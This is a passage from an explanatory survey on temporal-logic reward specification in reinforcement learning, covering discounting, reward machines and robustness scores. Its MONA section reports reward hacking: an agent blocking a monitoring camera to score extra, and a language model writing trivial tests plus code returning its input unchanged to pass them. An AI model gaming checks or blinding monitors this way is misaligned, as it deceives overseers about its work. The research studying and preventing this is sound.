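|---|---|---|
| Probability of satisfying F s₁ | 0.5 | 1 |
| Probability of reaching s₁ within 100 steps | 0.5 | 0.39 |
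| Probability of reaching s₁ within 1,000 steps | 0.5 | 0.99 |
| Geometric LTL, with a 1% chance of expiry per step | 0.495 | 0.328 |
| Discounted LTL | 0.495 | 0.328 |
| Eventual discounting | 50 | 100 |

The simplest change is to set a fixed deadline of H steps and use the exact but sparse reward from the region B example, which is 1 at the end for success and 0 otherwise. The rewards for success all arrive at the same step, so a discount would shrink them equally and could not change their order. In the four-state example, waiting is best for any deadline of 140 steps or more, but with a shorter deadline the gamble is more likely to succeed in time.

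A deadline also makes some different formulas equivalent. Alur, Bastani and colleagues (2023) point out in *Policy Synthesis and Reinforcement Learning for Discounted LTL* that "always eventually" and "eventually always" mean the same thing over a finite run. For the pendulum, G F up and F G up would both require only that it is upright at the last step.

In geometric LTL, Littman and colleagues make the deadline random by giving each temporal operator a fixed probability of expiring at every step. If that probability is 0.01, "eventually reach s₁" means "reach s₁ before a deadline that falls after 100 steps on average". Arriving at step n counts only if the operator has not yet expired, which has probability 0.99ⁿ. A discount of 0.99 would apply the same factor, so the gamble still scores higher than the certain success. Littman and colleagues acknowledge that their policies tend to favour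 quick success.

The random deadline makes the task easier to learn, because a small error in the estimated transition probabilities now causes only a small error in the satisfaction probability. The formula also records whether the agent has entered a bad state, so further visits add no further penalty. This lets it handle every slip probability below 1 in Littman and colleagues' two-action example.

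They also tried a two-part task on a grid of 25 cells. The agent had to reach a red cell without touching a blue one, then go to a green cell. It walked around a wall of blue cells to get to red, then straight through the wall to get to green, because the ban on blue ended once it reached red. Alur and colleagues consider the meaning of formulas with one operator inside another unclear. These formulas are harder to interpret because each operator has its own random deadline.

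Discounted LTL, which Alur and colleagues studied in 2023, gives each run a score between 0 and 1 instead of a verdict of true or false. With a discount factor λ, "eventually p" scores λⁿ if p first holds at step n, and 0 if it never does. "Always p" scores 1 − λⁿ if p first fails at step n, and 1 if it never fails. "And" takes the lower of two scores. An early success is better by definition, so the gamble is the correct answer here, not a mistake in translation.

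The scores can also rank a run that violates a formula in ordinary LTL above one that satisfies it. In the warehouse task, F g ∧ G ¬o, with λ = 0.99, one robot reaches the target at step 10 and hits a shelf at step 200. It scores 0.904 for reaching the target and 0.866 for avoiding obstacles, and its total score is the lower of the two, 0.866. A second robot reaches the target at step 20 and never hits anything, so it satisfies the formula, but it scores only 0.818.

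In exchange, discounted LTL works with standard learning algorithms. If all the operators in a formula share one discount factor, Alur and colleagues can translate the formula exactly into a reward machine, an automaton whose rewards can depend on earlier events. If the discount factors differ, the best policy may need unlimited memory, because the right moment to act can depend on how long the agent has already waited.

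Even then, there is a learning algorithm with a guaranteed limit on the number of trials it needs, but it is hardly practical. It ignores everything after some step T, beyond which nothing matters much, and treats each history of labels up to T as a separate state. With λ = 0.99 and a tolerance of 0.01, T is 459, so even a single proposition allows up to 2⁴⁵⁹ histories.

*Eventual Discounting Temporal Logic Counterfactual Experience Replay* (Voloshin, Verma and Yue, 2023) keeps the ordinary meaning of LTL but changes when the discount applies. The method first converts the formula into an automaton, a state machine that reads the labels of a run and tracks progress on the task. A run satisfies the formula if it visits the automaton's accepting states infinitely often. For F s₁, the automaton enters an accepting state when the agent reaches the goal and remains in that state.

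The agent earns 1 for each step in an accepting state, and only those steps count towards the discount, so waiting doesn't reduce the return. The waiting route has a return of 1 + γ + γ² + ⋯ = 100 no matter when the agent arrives, and the gamble has an expected return of half that. The impossibility proof doesn't apply because it relies on late rewards being nearly worthless.

Voloshin and colleagues give another example, in which raising an ordinary discount factor towards 1 does not help. A safe action leads to a loop that visits an accepting state every second step. A risky action leads with probability 0.6 to an accepting state that the agent never leaves, and otherwise to a dead end. At γ = 0.99, counting from the first accepting state, the safe action has an expected return of 50.3 and the risky one 60. As γ approaches 1, the loop's return approaches half that of a successful gamble,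 so any gamble with better than even odds eventually has the higher expected return. Under eventual discounting, the safe action has an expected return of 100 and the risky one 60.

For tasks that never end, the method is only approximately correct, because an agent can collect many rewards in accepting states and then fail. Voloshin and colleagues prove that the resulting policy falls short of the highest possible satisfaction probability by at most 2m × ln(1/γ), where m is the largest average number of accepting steps that any policy achieves in runs that fail. In the four-state example m is 0, so the method is exact. With γ = 0.99, the shortfall could be as much as 0.2 if m = 10, and if m = 50 the bound exceeds 1, so it guarantees nothing. The designer usually can't know m, because it depends on the transition probabilities.

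Voloshin and colleagues trained agents in four simulated environments, including a car on a circular track, and judged that the agents did what the formulas described. But outside the small grid worlds, they could not calculate the probability that the final policies satisfied the formulas.

### When a short horizon is useful

The four-state example shows that maximising a discounted return and satisfying F s₁ are different tasks, but it doesn't show that people want to satisfy F s₁. If ε were one in a million, the waiting route would take a million steps on average, and many people would sensibly prefer the gamble.

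Discounting also makes learning more stable. Jothimurugan and colleagues note that a small change in the transition probabilities changes a policy's discounted return only slightly, and that standard algorithms reliably converge on good policies for such returns. Suppose an agent has spent 1,000 steps in s₂ without reaching the goal. It can't tell whether s₂ is a trap or ε is 0.0001. The difference hardly matters under the discounted reward, because the waiting route is worth 0 if s₂ is a trap and about 1 if it isn't, out of a possible 99. Under F s₁, the satisfaction probability is 0 if s₂ is a trap and 1 if it isn't.

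*MONA* (Farquhar, Varma and colleagues, 2025) deliberately shortens the horizon to prevent multi-step reward hacking, in which an agent combines several actions to earn reward in a way its designers would not want. The method trains each action only on its immediate reward, which is equivalent to setting γ to 0, so the agent gains nothing by preparing a later hack. To keep the agent useful, an overseer adds a reward for actions that look likely to help later, judging them without seeing how they turn out.

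One experiment uses a 4 × 4 grid with two boxes and a hole. The agent is supposed to push one box into the hole. A camera watches the hole and ends the attempt when it detects a box going in. The agent gets a reward of 1 for each box it pushes in and loses 0.01 per step, with a limit of 50 steps. If it first blocks the camera with a box, it can push both boxes into the hole for a total reward of at least 1.5, while doing the task properly yields less than 1.

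Farquhar and colleagues calculated the overseer's approval from a policy that does the task properly. Agents that looked only one step ahead pushed in a single box, as intended, while agents with longer horizons more often blocked the camera. In a later reproduction, *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox* (2026), hacking occurred in 91.5% of cases with ordinary reinforcement learning and in none with MONA using ideal approval. MONA training also stopped an agent that had already learned to block the camera from doing so, which shows that it does more than keep agents from discovering the trick.

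When Farquhar and colleagues added random errors to the approval, agents needed to look further ahead to do the task reliably. Even with large errors, agents with some intermediate horizons still performed well without hacking.

They found a similar effect with a language model, Gemini 1.5 Flash, that wrote tests for a programming problem and then wrote code to pass them. Under ordinary training, the model learned to write trivial tests. Asked for a function that sorts a list, it wrote the same test ten times, using an already sorted list, and then wrote code that returned its input unchanged. With MONA, the model earned less training reward but did better on separate, high-quality tests.

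The myopia in MONA differs from that in the four-state example because the overseer supplies the missing foresight. An overseer who knew that s₂ leads to the goal would approve of waiting, so the agent would learn to wait, but it would learn to gamble if the overseer mistook s₂ for a trap.

The overseer must also not base approval on actual results. In an experiment on loan decisions, Farquhar and colleagues calculated approval by letting a fixed copy of the model finish the task, and multi-step hacking returned. MONA does not prevent hacks that take a single step, such as code that lists the expected test answers.

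MONA may also prevent an agent from learning good strategies that its overseer doesn't understand. Farquhar and colleagues gave the example of Move 37, which the Go program AlphaGo played against Lee Sedol in 2016. Top players first thought it was a blunder, so an overseer would probably not have approved it. Partly because of this drawback, Farquhar and colleagues advised against using MONA on the AI systems of early 2025 and recommended better monitoring instead.

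## An office delivery robot whose reward needs memory

In the four-state example, the reward failed because discounting reduced the value of a certain success that could come late. A reward can also fail because success depends on something the agent did earlier that its current state doesn't record. *Using Reward Machines for High-Level Task Specification and Decomposition in Reinforcement Learning* (Toro Icarte, Klassen and colleagues, 2018) illustrates this with a robot in an office building. The building is a grid, and the robot moves one cell up, down, left or right at each step. It picks up coffee by entering a cell with a coffee machine and delivers it by entering the office. Some cells contain decorations, which break if the robot steps on them. The task is to bring coffee to the office without breaking a decoration. The state records only the robot's position.

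### Why the position is not enough

In a simple example, three cells lie in a row, with the office on the left, a hall in the middle and a coffee machine on the right. The robot starts in the hall and should go right, come back and then go left. It therefore has to move in different directions on its two visits to the hall, even though its position is the same.

A reward based on position has the same problem. Moving from the hall into the office completes the task if the robot has coffee and achieves nothing if it doesn't, but the reward must be the same in both cases. If the reward is 1, the robot can earn it without getting coffee. An extra reward for reaching the coffee machine doesn't help, because the robot can collect it repeatedly by stepping in and out.

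No other reward on positions and actions would work either. In a finite MDP with discounting, some optimal policy takes one fixed action in each state. Here, such a policy always goes left from the hall or always goes right, so it never delivers coffee. Choosing at random in the hall would eventually complete the delivery, but it would take seven steps on average instead of three.

A designer could fix this by adding a state variable that records whether the robot has coffee. Longer tasks need more such variables, and a designer can easily miss one. An automaton built from a formula supplies them automatically.

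### From the formula to an automaton

Let c, o and d mean that the robot is at a coffee machine, at the office and on a decoration. The task is then

¬d U (c ∧ (¬d U o)),

which means that the robot breaks no decoration before it gets coffee, and none between getting the coffee and reaching the office. This formula is "co-safe", which means that whenever a run satisfies it, some finite part of the run is enough to prove it. Every co-safe formula has a matching deterministic finite automaton, a state machine with finitely many states and exactly one next state for each input.

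Formula progression is one way to build the automaton. After each step, a program rewrites the formula to describe only what the robot still has to do. *Teaching Multiple Tasks to an RL Agent using LTL* (Toro Icarte, Klassen and colleagues, 2018) used this method to track what remains of a task. The rule for "until" is that φ U ψ holds now if ψ holds now, or if φ holds now and φ U ψ holds from the next step.

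At the start, the whole formula remains. An empty cell leaves it unchanged, and so does the office, because the robot has no coffee yet. A decoration makes the formula false. A coffee machine reduces it to ¬d U o. (The rule actually gives "¬d U o or the whole formula", but any run that satisfies the whole formula also satisfies ¬d U o, so the second part is redundant.) From ¬d U o, the office makes the formula true and a decoration makes it false. Each distinct remainder becomes one state of the automaton:

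| Automaton state | What remains | After an empty cell | After a coffee machine | After the office | After a decoration |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| u₀, no coffee yet | ¬d U (c ∧ (¬d U o)) | u₀ | u₁ | u₀ | u₂ |
| u₁, has coffee | ¬d U o | u₁ | u₁ | u₃ | u₂ |
| u₂, failed | false | u₂ | u₂ | u₂ | u₂ |
| u₃, delivered | true | u₃ | u₃ | u₃ | u₃ |

According to *Do It for HER* (Olivieri, Gianola and colleagues, 2026), most researchers who specify rewards in logic use LTLf, a version of LTL for runs that end. LTLf goes back to De Giacomo and Vardi (2013). In LTLf, G ¬d means that the robot breaks no decoration before the run ends, so the task could also be written as F (c ∧ F o) ∧ G ¬d. As in the warehouse example, the two formulas give different results if the robot breaks something after it arrives. Tasks that never end, such as patrols, need automata with a different rule for success.

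### The product MDP

The product MDP combines the environment with the automaton. Each of its states is a pair (s, u), where s is the robot's position and u is the automaton state. If the robot takes action a in (s, u), it reaches (s′, u′) with probability P(s′ | s, a), provided that the label of s′ takes the automaton from u to u′. Otherwise the probability is 0. A building with 100 cells and a four-state automaton gives at most 400 pairs.

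The reward is 1 for moving from u₁ to u₃ and 0 for everything else. In this run through the three cells, the robot first goes to the office without coffee:

| Step | Move | Position | Automaton state | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | – | hall | u₀ | – |
| 1 | left | office | u₀ | 0 |
| 2 | right | hall | u₀ | 0 |
| 3 | right | coffee machine | u₁ | 0 |
| 4 | left | hall | u₁ | 0 |
| 5 | left | office | u₃ | 1 |

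The robot makes the same move from the hall to the office at steps 1 and 5, but it earns 0 the first time and 1 the second. The best policy goes right in (hall, u₀) and left in (hall, u₁). Because the reward now depends only on the current pair, the action and the next pair, any standard algorithm can learn this policy. The algorithm doesn't need to list all the pairs in advance. In *Adaptive Reward Design for Reinforcement Learning*, Kwon, ElSayed-Aly and Feng (2024) update the automaton state after each move, so the agent builds the product MDP as it explores.

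### Reward machines

A reward machine is an automaton that also pays rewards. Toro Icarte, Klassen and colleagues (2020), in *Reward Machines*, define it as a tuple ⟨U, u₀, F, δᵤ, δᵣ⟩:

- U is a finite set of states, and u₀ is the starting state.
- F is a set of terminal states, which end the run.
- δᵤ takes a state in U and the set of propositions that are true, and returns the next state.
- δᵣ takes a state in U and returns a reward function, which gives a number for each position, action and next position.

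In a simple reward machine, δᵣ returns a number that depends only on the machine's state and which propositions are true. The coffee automaton with its single reward of 1 is a simple reward machine in which U contains u₀ and u₁, and F contains u₂ and u₃.

Reward machines can do more than reward an agent for satisfying a formula. One of the 2020 experiments used a simulated cheetah-like robot that had to run back and forth between two points. Its reward machine had no terminal states. It gave a reward of 1,000 for each lap and subtracted a small amount for using force at the joints. An ordinary reward function is a reward machine with only one state.

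*LTL and Beyond* (Camacho, Toro Icarte and colleagues, 2019) proposed reward machines as a common format for rewards specified in LTL and several other formal languages. It showed how to translate these languages into reward machines automatically, so a learning algorithm for reward machines can work with all of them.

### Reusing experience

Most reinforcement learning algorithms receive numerical rewards but not the rule that generates them. Toro Icarte and colleagues point out that the rule doesn't need to be hidden, since a programmer wrote it. An algorithm that has the reward machine can work out what reward any move would have produced in every other machine state.

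Their method works with Q-learning, which keeps an estimate q(s, u, a) of the return from taking action a in (s, u) and acting as well as possible afterwards. After each move, Q-learning shifts this estimate towards

r + γ max q(s′, u′, a′),

where r is the reward and the maximum is over the next action a′. Ordinary Q-learning makes one such update per move. With experience reuse, the algorithm makes one for every non-terminal machine state, using the next state and reward that the machine would have produced from there.

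Suppose the estimates start at 0, γ is 0.9 and each update replaces the old estimate completely. At step 1 of the run above, the robot enters the office without coffee and earns nothing. The same move in u₁ would have earned 1, so the algorithm sets q(hall, u₁, left) to 1 before the robot has carried any coffee. At step 4, the algorithm uses this estimate to raise q(coffee machine, u₁, left) to 0.9. If the robot repeats the run, q(hall, u₀, right) rises to 0.81 at step 3, which gives the robot a reason to fetch coffee first. Ordinary Q-learning would not raise q(hall, u₀, right) to 0.81 until the third run.

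The extra updates are valid because the robot's movements don't depend on the machine state. So Q-learning with a lookup table of estimates still converges to an optimal policy, as long as the agent keeps trying every action in every pair of environment state and machine state. If a full cup made the robot slower, the designer would have to add the cup to the environment's state.

Toro Icarte and colleagues tested the idea in 2018 on four office tasks: delivering coffee, delivering mail, delivering both, and visiting four marked locations, all without breaking a decoration. Over 30 trials of 50,000 steps, the agent that reused experience quickly learned optimal policies, while ordinary Q-learning on the product MDP had not found them by the end. Agents that learned a separate policy for each subtask also learned quickly, but their routes were worse because they went to the nearest coffee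 machine even when a more distant one would have made the whole trip shorter.

The 2020 experiments showed the same pattern over 60 trials. Experience reuse still performed best when the agent trained only on the hardest task, delivering both coffee and mail, but its advantage was smaller. The cheetah robot averaged nine laps with experience reuse and about six with separately learned subtasks. The standard algorithm, which used neither method, did no better than random movement, even after 30 million steps.

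Experience reuse helps most when an agent working on one part of a task happens to complete another, as when the robot walks into the office before it has coffee. In a second cheetah task, the cheetah had to run past a series of markers and earned its reward only at the last one. Practising one stretch rarely produced success on another. Learning the subtasks separately worked best, and the cheetah reached the last marker in under 90 steps. With experience reuse, it got there in 120 steps in some runs, but the method was unreliable.

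### Rewarding progress through the automaton

An automaton also shows how far the task has progressed, so a designer can use it to create intermediate rewards. Toro Icarte and colleagues did this with potential-based shaping. They calculated the best possible return from each machine state as if the agent could make any proposition true at will. With γ = 0.9, that return is 0.9 from u₀ and 1 from u₁. The potentials are the negatives of these values.

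The resulting bonuses look odd, since each step without coffee earns 0.09 and breaking a decoration before getting coffee earns 0.9. But wandering forever without coffee also earns 0.09 × (1 + 0.9 + 0.81 + ⋯) = 0.9, so breaking a decoration is no better than wandering, just as under the original reward. These bonuses sped up Q-learning in the grid worlds but did not help in the continuous environments.

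Progress rewards that are not potential-based can give a higher return to a policy that leaves the task unfinished than to one that completes it. In an example from Kwon and colleagues, a robot has 25 steps to collect an orange flag and a blue flag while avoiding a yellow one. It earns 1 for each flag it collects, with γ = 0.9. One policy collects a blue flag at step 10 and then runs out of time, for a return of 0.9⁹, or about 0.39. Another completes the task by collecting the orange flag at step 16 and a different blue flag at step 20, but its return is only 0.9¹⁵ + 0.9¹⁹, or about 0.34.

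Kwon and colleagues then tried adding a penalty for each step without progress. The policy that earned the highest return now walked straight to the yellow flag, because failing early ended the penalties. They solved this by adjusting the rewards during training. If the agent keeps getting stuck at one flag, the reward for completing the task rises, in their example from 1 to 101. Agents trained this way generally learned faster and completed their tasks more often than agents trained with earlier methods, including experience reuse. The formula made these failures easy to detect, because the automaton shows whether a run completed the task, whatever its return.

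### Tasks that a reward on states cannot express

The coffee task is one of many that a reward on the current state can't capture. In *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward*, Abel, Dabney and colleagues (2021) studied Markov rewards, which depend only on the current state, the action and the next state. They described a task in three ways, as a set of acceptable policies, a ranking of policies or a ranking of trajectories. For each, they proved that some tasks have no matching Markov reward.

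In one of their examples, an agent has the same two actions in each of two states, and the task is to use each action in exactly one state. If both acceptable policies have the highest return, then both actions are optimal in both states, so using the same action everywhere is also optimal, even though the task forbids it. The task "always move in the same direction" on a grid has a similar problem.

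Abel and colleagues found such tasks in nearly every setting they tried. They generated random sets of acceptable policies for small environments, typically with four states and three actions, and some of these sets had no matching reward. They also found an efficient algorithm that constructs a matching reward or reports that none exists, but it requires a model of the environment. A task can have a matching reward in each of several environments but no single reward that works in all of them, which supports Littman and colleagues' complaint about rewards that don't carry over between environments.

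Memory solves part of this problem. If the agent alternates between the two states, a reward function that depends on the previous action can reward switching actions. For "always move in the same direction", a reward machine can store the first direction and penalise any change. But even with memory, a reward can't distinguish between two policies that differ only in states the agent never reaches, because they produce identical runs.

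Bowling, Martin and colleagues (2022), in *Settling the Reward Hypothesis*, object to defining a goal as a set of policies, because the agent then has little left to work out. They start from preferences between outcomes, where an outcome is a history of observations and actions, or a lottery over several histories. They ask when maximising a sum of rewards matches these preferences. Four classical conditions from decision theory are enough if the reward can depend on the whole history:

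- Completeness: for any two lotteries, the designer prefers one or is indifferent.
- Transitivity: preferences do not go round in circles.
- Independence: if the designer prefers A to B, mixing each with the same chance of C does not reverse the preference.
- Continuity: if B ranks between A and C, some mixture of A and C is exactly as good as B.

These conditions guarantee that every history h has a utility u(h) whose average determines the designer's preferences. The reward for each new event is then the change in utility. In the coffee task, utility stays at 0 until the delivery and then rises to 1.

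A Markov reward needs a fifth condition: the utility of a history that starts with event t and continues with h must equal r(t) + γ(t)u(h), where the discount γ(t) may vary with the event. The coffee task violates this condition when the robot observes only its position. Suppose t is picking up coffee. Without coffee, going to the office and staying in the hall both have a utility of 0. After t, going to the office has a utility of 1 and staying in the hall has a utility of 0. But the condition requires both utilities to equal r(t) + γ(t) × 0, which is a single number.

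### Limits that remain with memory

A reward machine has finite memory. It can record that the robot has coffee, or count to ten with enough states, but it can't keep an unlimited count. So no reward machine can check that the robot has delivered as many letters as cups of coffee when there is no limit on deliveries. Memory also doesn't stop discounting from giving too little weight to distant rewards, since the impossibility proof by Alur and colleagues covers rewards that depend on the whole history.

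Some goals conflict with the independence condition. Suppose an office manager accepts at most a 5% risk of a broken decoration and, within that limit, wants the highest chance of a delivery. The manager is choosing between these policies:

| Option | Risk of breakage | Chance of delivery | Acceptable |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 4% | 90% | yes |
| B | 0% | 80% | yes |
| C | 8% | 90% | no |
| Coin toss between A and C | 6% | 90% | no |
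| Coin toss between B and C | 4% | 85% | yes |

The manager prefers A to B, but prefers the coin toss with B to the coin toss with A. No single reward can produce this ranking, even if it depends on the robot's entire history, because expected return satisfies the independence axiom. Ranking by the probability of satisfying a temporal-logic formula has the same limitation, since that probability is also an average over runs.

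Bowling and colleagues connect the independence condition to risk-averse and multi-objective reinforcement learning. Skalse and Abate have studied both, along with "modal" tasks, which concern what an agent could do, such as "always be able to return to the charger." If the robot never tries to return, its run looks the same whether or not a door has locked behind it, so neither a reward on histories nor an LTL formula can distinguish the two cases without further information about the environment.

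Using several rewards removes some of these limits. In *On the Expressivity of Multidimensional Markov Reward*, Miura (2023) proved that a designer can use several Markov rewards to single out any set of deterministic policies, apart from degenerate cases.

The automaton also depends on correct labels. If a faulty sensor registers coffee in an empty cup, the automaton moves to u₁ and the robot earns its reward for delivering the empty cup. Toro Icarte and colleagues assume perfect detectors and acknowledge that this is unrealistic for many real problems.

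### How much memory a task needs

The idea of adding just enough memory to the state predates reward machines by more than 20 years. In *Rewarding Behaviors* (1996), Bacchus, Boutilier and Grove considered a robot that should be rewarded for delivering coffee only if someone had asked for it. They wrote such rewards in a temporal logic about the past, with operators such as "previously", "once" and "since", because a reward should depend on what has already happened. They could also use it to limit the reward to the first delivery after a request, or to deliveries within k steps.

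Their algorithm labels each state with the relevant history, which turns the problem into an ordinary MDP. They used it for planning with known transition probabilities, whereas reward machines apply the same idea to agents that must learn by acting.

Bacchus and colleagues also showed how quickly the memory can grow. If P and Q are the only propositions and the reward requires Q now and P two steps ago, the four original states become 12. For "P held n steps ago", the agent must remember whether P held at each of the last n steps, which gives 2ⁿ possible histories, or 1,024 for n = 10. One version of their algorithm produces the smallest possible MDP, but the sets of formulas it builds in the process can grow doubly exponentially.

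Formula progression shows how the number of states can grow doubly exponentially. Each remainder combines parts of the original formula using "and", "or" and "not". With n parts, up to 2^(2ⁿ) combinations have different meanings, which is 256 for three parts and more than four billion for five. This is a worst case, and the coffee formula needs only four states. But ordinary tasks can still need many states. If a robot must collect k items in any order, the automaton has to distinguish 2ᵏ sets of collected items.

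A larger automaton also makes experience reuse slower, because the algorithm makes an update for every machine state. In the 2020 experiments, training on all four office tasks took 32 seconds with reuse and 3 seconds without it. In a harder environment with moving balls, training took 23 hours with reuse and 3 hours without it. The extra computation can be worthwhile for a physical robot, whose movements take far longer than the updates. If there are too many machine states, the algorithm can make updates for only a random selection of them. Some newer agents replace the automaton with a neural network that takes the formula as input.

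### Formulas about objects and quantities

The coffee robot still needs a hand-written labelling function for c, o and d. Olivieri and colleagues move that code into the formula. In their example, a warehouse robot has to reach an object's position, and the object must have the right identifier and not be too heavy. The condition is

(x − xₒ)² + (y − yₒ)² < r² ∧ i = "H123" ∧ weight < 10,

where (x, y) is the robot's position, (xₒ, yₒ) is the object's position and i is the object's identifier. A general-purpose solver checks whether the condition holds, so changing the object or the weight limit requires no new detector. The full logic can also compare a quantity with its value at the next step, which makes some questions about formulas impossible for any algorithm to decide. Olivieri and colleagues therefore restrict it to a simpler part, whose formulas still translate into finite automata.

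Writing the target's coordinates into the formula gives the agent another way to learn from failure. If the robot was sent to (5, 5) but ended up at (3, 4), the algorithm can store the attempt as a success at reaching (3, 4). This technique, called hindsight experience replay, changes the target, while the reuse method of Toro Icarte and colleagues changes the machine state. Olivieri and colleagues combined the two and got better results on robot-control tasks with complex goals than with machine-state reuse alone. Their formulas still need values for x, y and weight, so a robot with only a camera would have to estimate these first.

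## A robot arm rewarded by how nearly it satisfies a formula

The coffee robot earns a reward only for a completed delivery, so it learns no more from a run that nearly succeeded than from one that made no progress. When a robot's state consists of real numbers, such as distances, a failed run can also be scored by how nearly it satisfies the formula. In *Reinforcement Learning With Temporal Logic Rewards*, Li, Vasile and Belta (2016) used such a score to teach Baxter, a two-armed industrial robot, to put a slice of bread in a toaster.

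The robot receives 21 numbers: the angles and speeds of one arm's seven joints, the position and orientation of its hand, and how far its gripper is open. Twenty times a second, it chooses a speed for each joint and an opening for the gripper. The task is

G ¬(table ∨ toaster) ∧ F slot ∧ (closed U slot) ∧ G (slot → X G open),

where → means "if … then". The four parts have these meanings:

- The hand never enters the space that the table or the toaster occupies.
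- The hand eventually reaches the slot.
- The gripper stays closed until the hand reaches the slot.
- Once the hand has reached the slot, the gripper is open from the next step onwards.

The formula doesn't include the bread, and the cameras tracked only the hand, so a robot that made the same movements with an empty gripper would also satisfy the formula.

### The robustness degree

The score is called the robustness degree. It is positive if a trajectory satisfies the formula and negative if it violates it, and its size shows by how much. The calculation starts with predicates, which compare a measured quantity with a threshold. "The distance to the goal is less than 0.2 m" becomes the margin 0.2 − distance. The margins are then combined as follows:

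| Formula | Robustness degree |
|---|---|
| ¬φ | The robustness of φ with its sign reversed |
| φ ∧ ψ | The smaller of the two |
| φ ∨ ψ | The larger of the two |
| G φ | The smallest value of φ over all steps |
| F φ | The largest value of φ over all steps |

For φ U ψ, the program goes through every step at which ψ could come true. For each one, it takes the smaller of ψ's value at that step and φ's lowest value before it, then keeps the largest result.

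Suppose an arm must eventually come within 0.2 m of a goal and always stay more than 0.1 m from an obstacle. It makes this three-step run:

| | Step 0 | Step 1 | Step 2 | Whole run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Distance to the goal (m) | 1.0 | 0.5 | 0.1 | – |
| Goal margin | −0.8 | −0.3 | 0.1 | Largest: 0.1 |
| Distance to the obstacle (m) | 0.6 | 0.15 | 0.4 | – |
| Obstacle margin | 0.5 | 0.05 | 0.3 | Smallest: 0.05 |

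"And" takes the smaller of 0.1 and 0.05, so the run's robustness is 0.05. The arm's position could be off by almost 5 cm at every step and the run would still satisfy the formula. If the run had ended after step 1, it would have scored −0.3, or −0.8 if it had ended after step 0. A reward of 1 for success and 0 for failure would give both shorter runs 0, but robustness gives the longer one a higher score because it got closer.

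### Tests against hand-built rewards

Li and colleagues first simulated a three-jointed arm moving in a plane. In one task, it had to reach a goal and stay there while avoiding two obstacles. In the other, it had to visit three goals in a fixed order, without returning to any, while avoiding three obstacles. They compared the robustness reward with two hand-built ones. One of these gave fixed amounts, such as 5 for being at the goal and −2 for being inside an obstacle. The other was a weighted sum of distances, whose weights they chose by systematic search.

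Over four training runs per reward, the robustness reward gave the best results on both tasks. The tuned distance reward did about as well on the simpler task but clearly worse on the three-goal task, and the fixed rewards were too sparse for the agent to learn a useful policy. However, Li and colleagues scored every agent by robustness, which only the agents given the robustness reward had been trained to maximise.

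The toast experiment had a more independent test. The robot trained for 80 rounds of ten attempts, each lasting about six seconds. During training, the researchers removed the toaster and let the hand pass through the space it would occupy, with a penalty that grew with depth. The comparison reward combined the distance to the slot, the distance to the toaster and the error in the gripper's opening, using three hand-tuned weights. In ten test attempts, the formula-trained policy succeeded every time, while the policy trained on the comparison reward failed because it had not learned when to open the gripper.

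Li and colleagues attribute the competing reward's failure largely to its weights. If the weight on reaching the slot is much larger than the weight on the gripper, the robot neglects the gripper. Trying many combinations of weights on a physical robot would take too long. The experiment therefore shows that the formula avoided this tuning, but a better-tuned reward might also have worked.

### Adding time limits

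Li and colleagues call their language truncated linear temporal logic. It applies to finite runs of any length, and its operators need no deadlines. The more widely used signal temporal logic (STL) also has predicates about real numbers, but attaches a time interval to each temporal operator. Aksaray, Jones and colleagues (2016), in *Q-Learning for Robust Satisfaction of Signal Temporal Logic Specifications*, give the example "visit regions A and B every 3 minutes" during a 10-minute mission:

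G[0,7] (F[0,3] A ∧ F[0,3] B).

At every moment from minute 0 to minute 7, the arm must visit each region within the next 3 minutes. The outer interval stops at minute 7 because the last 3-minute window ends at minute 10. Robustness follows the same rules as before, with each minimum or maximum taken over the stated interval.

These intervals can express the response times that Pnueli left aside. Li and colleagues object to requiring them. A designer who wants a robot to put a beer in the fridge would have to say how long the robot may take to open the door, and a limit too short for its motors would make the task impossible.

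Two studies compared agents trained to maximise robustness with agents trained to maximise the probability of satisfying the formula. *Robust Satisfaction of Temporal Logic Specifications via Reinforcement Learning* (Jones, Aksaray and colleagues, 2015) used a simulated robot that had to enter a blue region and a green region every 4 time units. After 1,200 training runs, the robustness-trained robot satisfied the formula every time and the probability-trained robot never did. The second study, by Aksaray and colleagues, used a similar task with 2,000 training runs. The robustness-trained agent satisfied the formula in 93.6% of test runs, compared with 73.2% for the probability-trained agent.

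Agents trained to maximise satisfaction probability satisfied the formula less often than agents trained to maximise robustness, although with unlimited training they would do at least as well. They get no useful feedback until they happen to satisfy the formula, whereas robustness gives partial credit for almost alternating between the regions. On easier tasks, such as reaching a single region, both kinds of agent succeeded almost every time. Robustness is also useful when no policy can satisfy the formula, because all policies then have a satisfaction probability of 0, but those that come closest still have the highest robustness.

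### What the minimum hides

The robustness of a long and complicated run can depend on one measurement. In the three-step example, the score of 0.05 comes from the distance to the obstacle at step 1. The score would have been the same even if the arm had finished exactly at the goal.

This can slow learning. Suppose the toast robot's hand misses the slot, with a margin of −0.4, and its gripper timing has a margin of −0.1. If the robot learns the right timing, its score is still −0.4. *Average-based Robustness for Continuous-Time Signal Temporal Logic* (2019) calls this "masking", and uses "locality" for the related problem that a single moment decides the score. *LogSTOP* (2025) shows the same effect with a detector's scores for "pedestrian", where raising one score from 0.6 to 0.9 left the robustness unchanged.

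Li and colleagues see an advantage in the minimum because it directs the robot's effort to whichever part of the task scores lowest. A hand-built sum, by contrast, keeps rewarding extra distance from the toaster even when there is no risk of collision.

Other researchers have looked for scores that reward progress on every part. Varnai and Dimarogonas (2020), in *On Robustness Metrics for Learning STL Tasks*, designed a family of scores to speed up learning. *Study of Signal Temporal Logic Robustness Metrics for Robotic Tasks Optimization* (2021) compares several scores and lists properties they should have. These include "shadow-lifting", which means that partial progress raises the score, and soundness, which means that the score is at least zero exactly when the run satisfies the formula. A plain average has the shadow-lifting property but is not sound. For example, margins of 0.5 and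 −0.3 average 0.1, although one part of the formula is false.

The minimum also compares margins in different units. Baxter's gripper opening runs from 0 to 100, while its hand moves by fractions of a metre. Without rescaling, the minimum of a gripper margin of −20 and a slot margin of −0.4 would be −20, so the robot would work only on its gripper. Li and colleagues rescaled the gripper margins by hand and acknowledged that the method depends on this. Rescaling can't turn a success into a failure, because it doesn't change the margins' signs. But it sets how many units of gripper opening are worth a centimetre of hand movement, much like the weights in a hand-built reward.

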